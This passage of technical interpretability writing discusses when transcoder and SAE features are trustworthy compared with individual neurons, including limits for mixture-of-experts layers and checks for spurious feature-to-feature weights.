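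A feature without a matching neuron needs other support. It is useful evidence if the feature reappears when training is repeated with a second seed, though public releases seldom include one. One can also check whether a few neurons together account for the feature, as they do for "red". If neither check succeeds, the feature may be one of many ways to divide a region that the model uses, and it is safer to describe the whole group of related features than a single feature or connection. Transcoders are most worth this extra effort in early layers, where neuron features are rarer and specific concepts such as word pairs are common.

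Neurons are the better choice when a transcoder has few features relative to the number of neurons in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as neurons. In practice, this rules out most transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many small networks and use only a few of them on each token. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, and a transcoder trained on it had counterparts for only about a quarter of them. The advice is tentative because the main results come from base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters that don't use a mixture of experts.

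A large weight between two features can mean little in practice, even when both features match neurons. A researcher can check such a weight by running the intervention test described earlier on the two neurons in the original model. With SAE features, it helps to record the later feature's score before the selection rule is applied, as well as its final activation. If the activation jumps while the score barely changes, the apparent connection is mostly an effect of the selection rule's cutoff.
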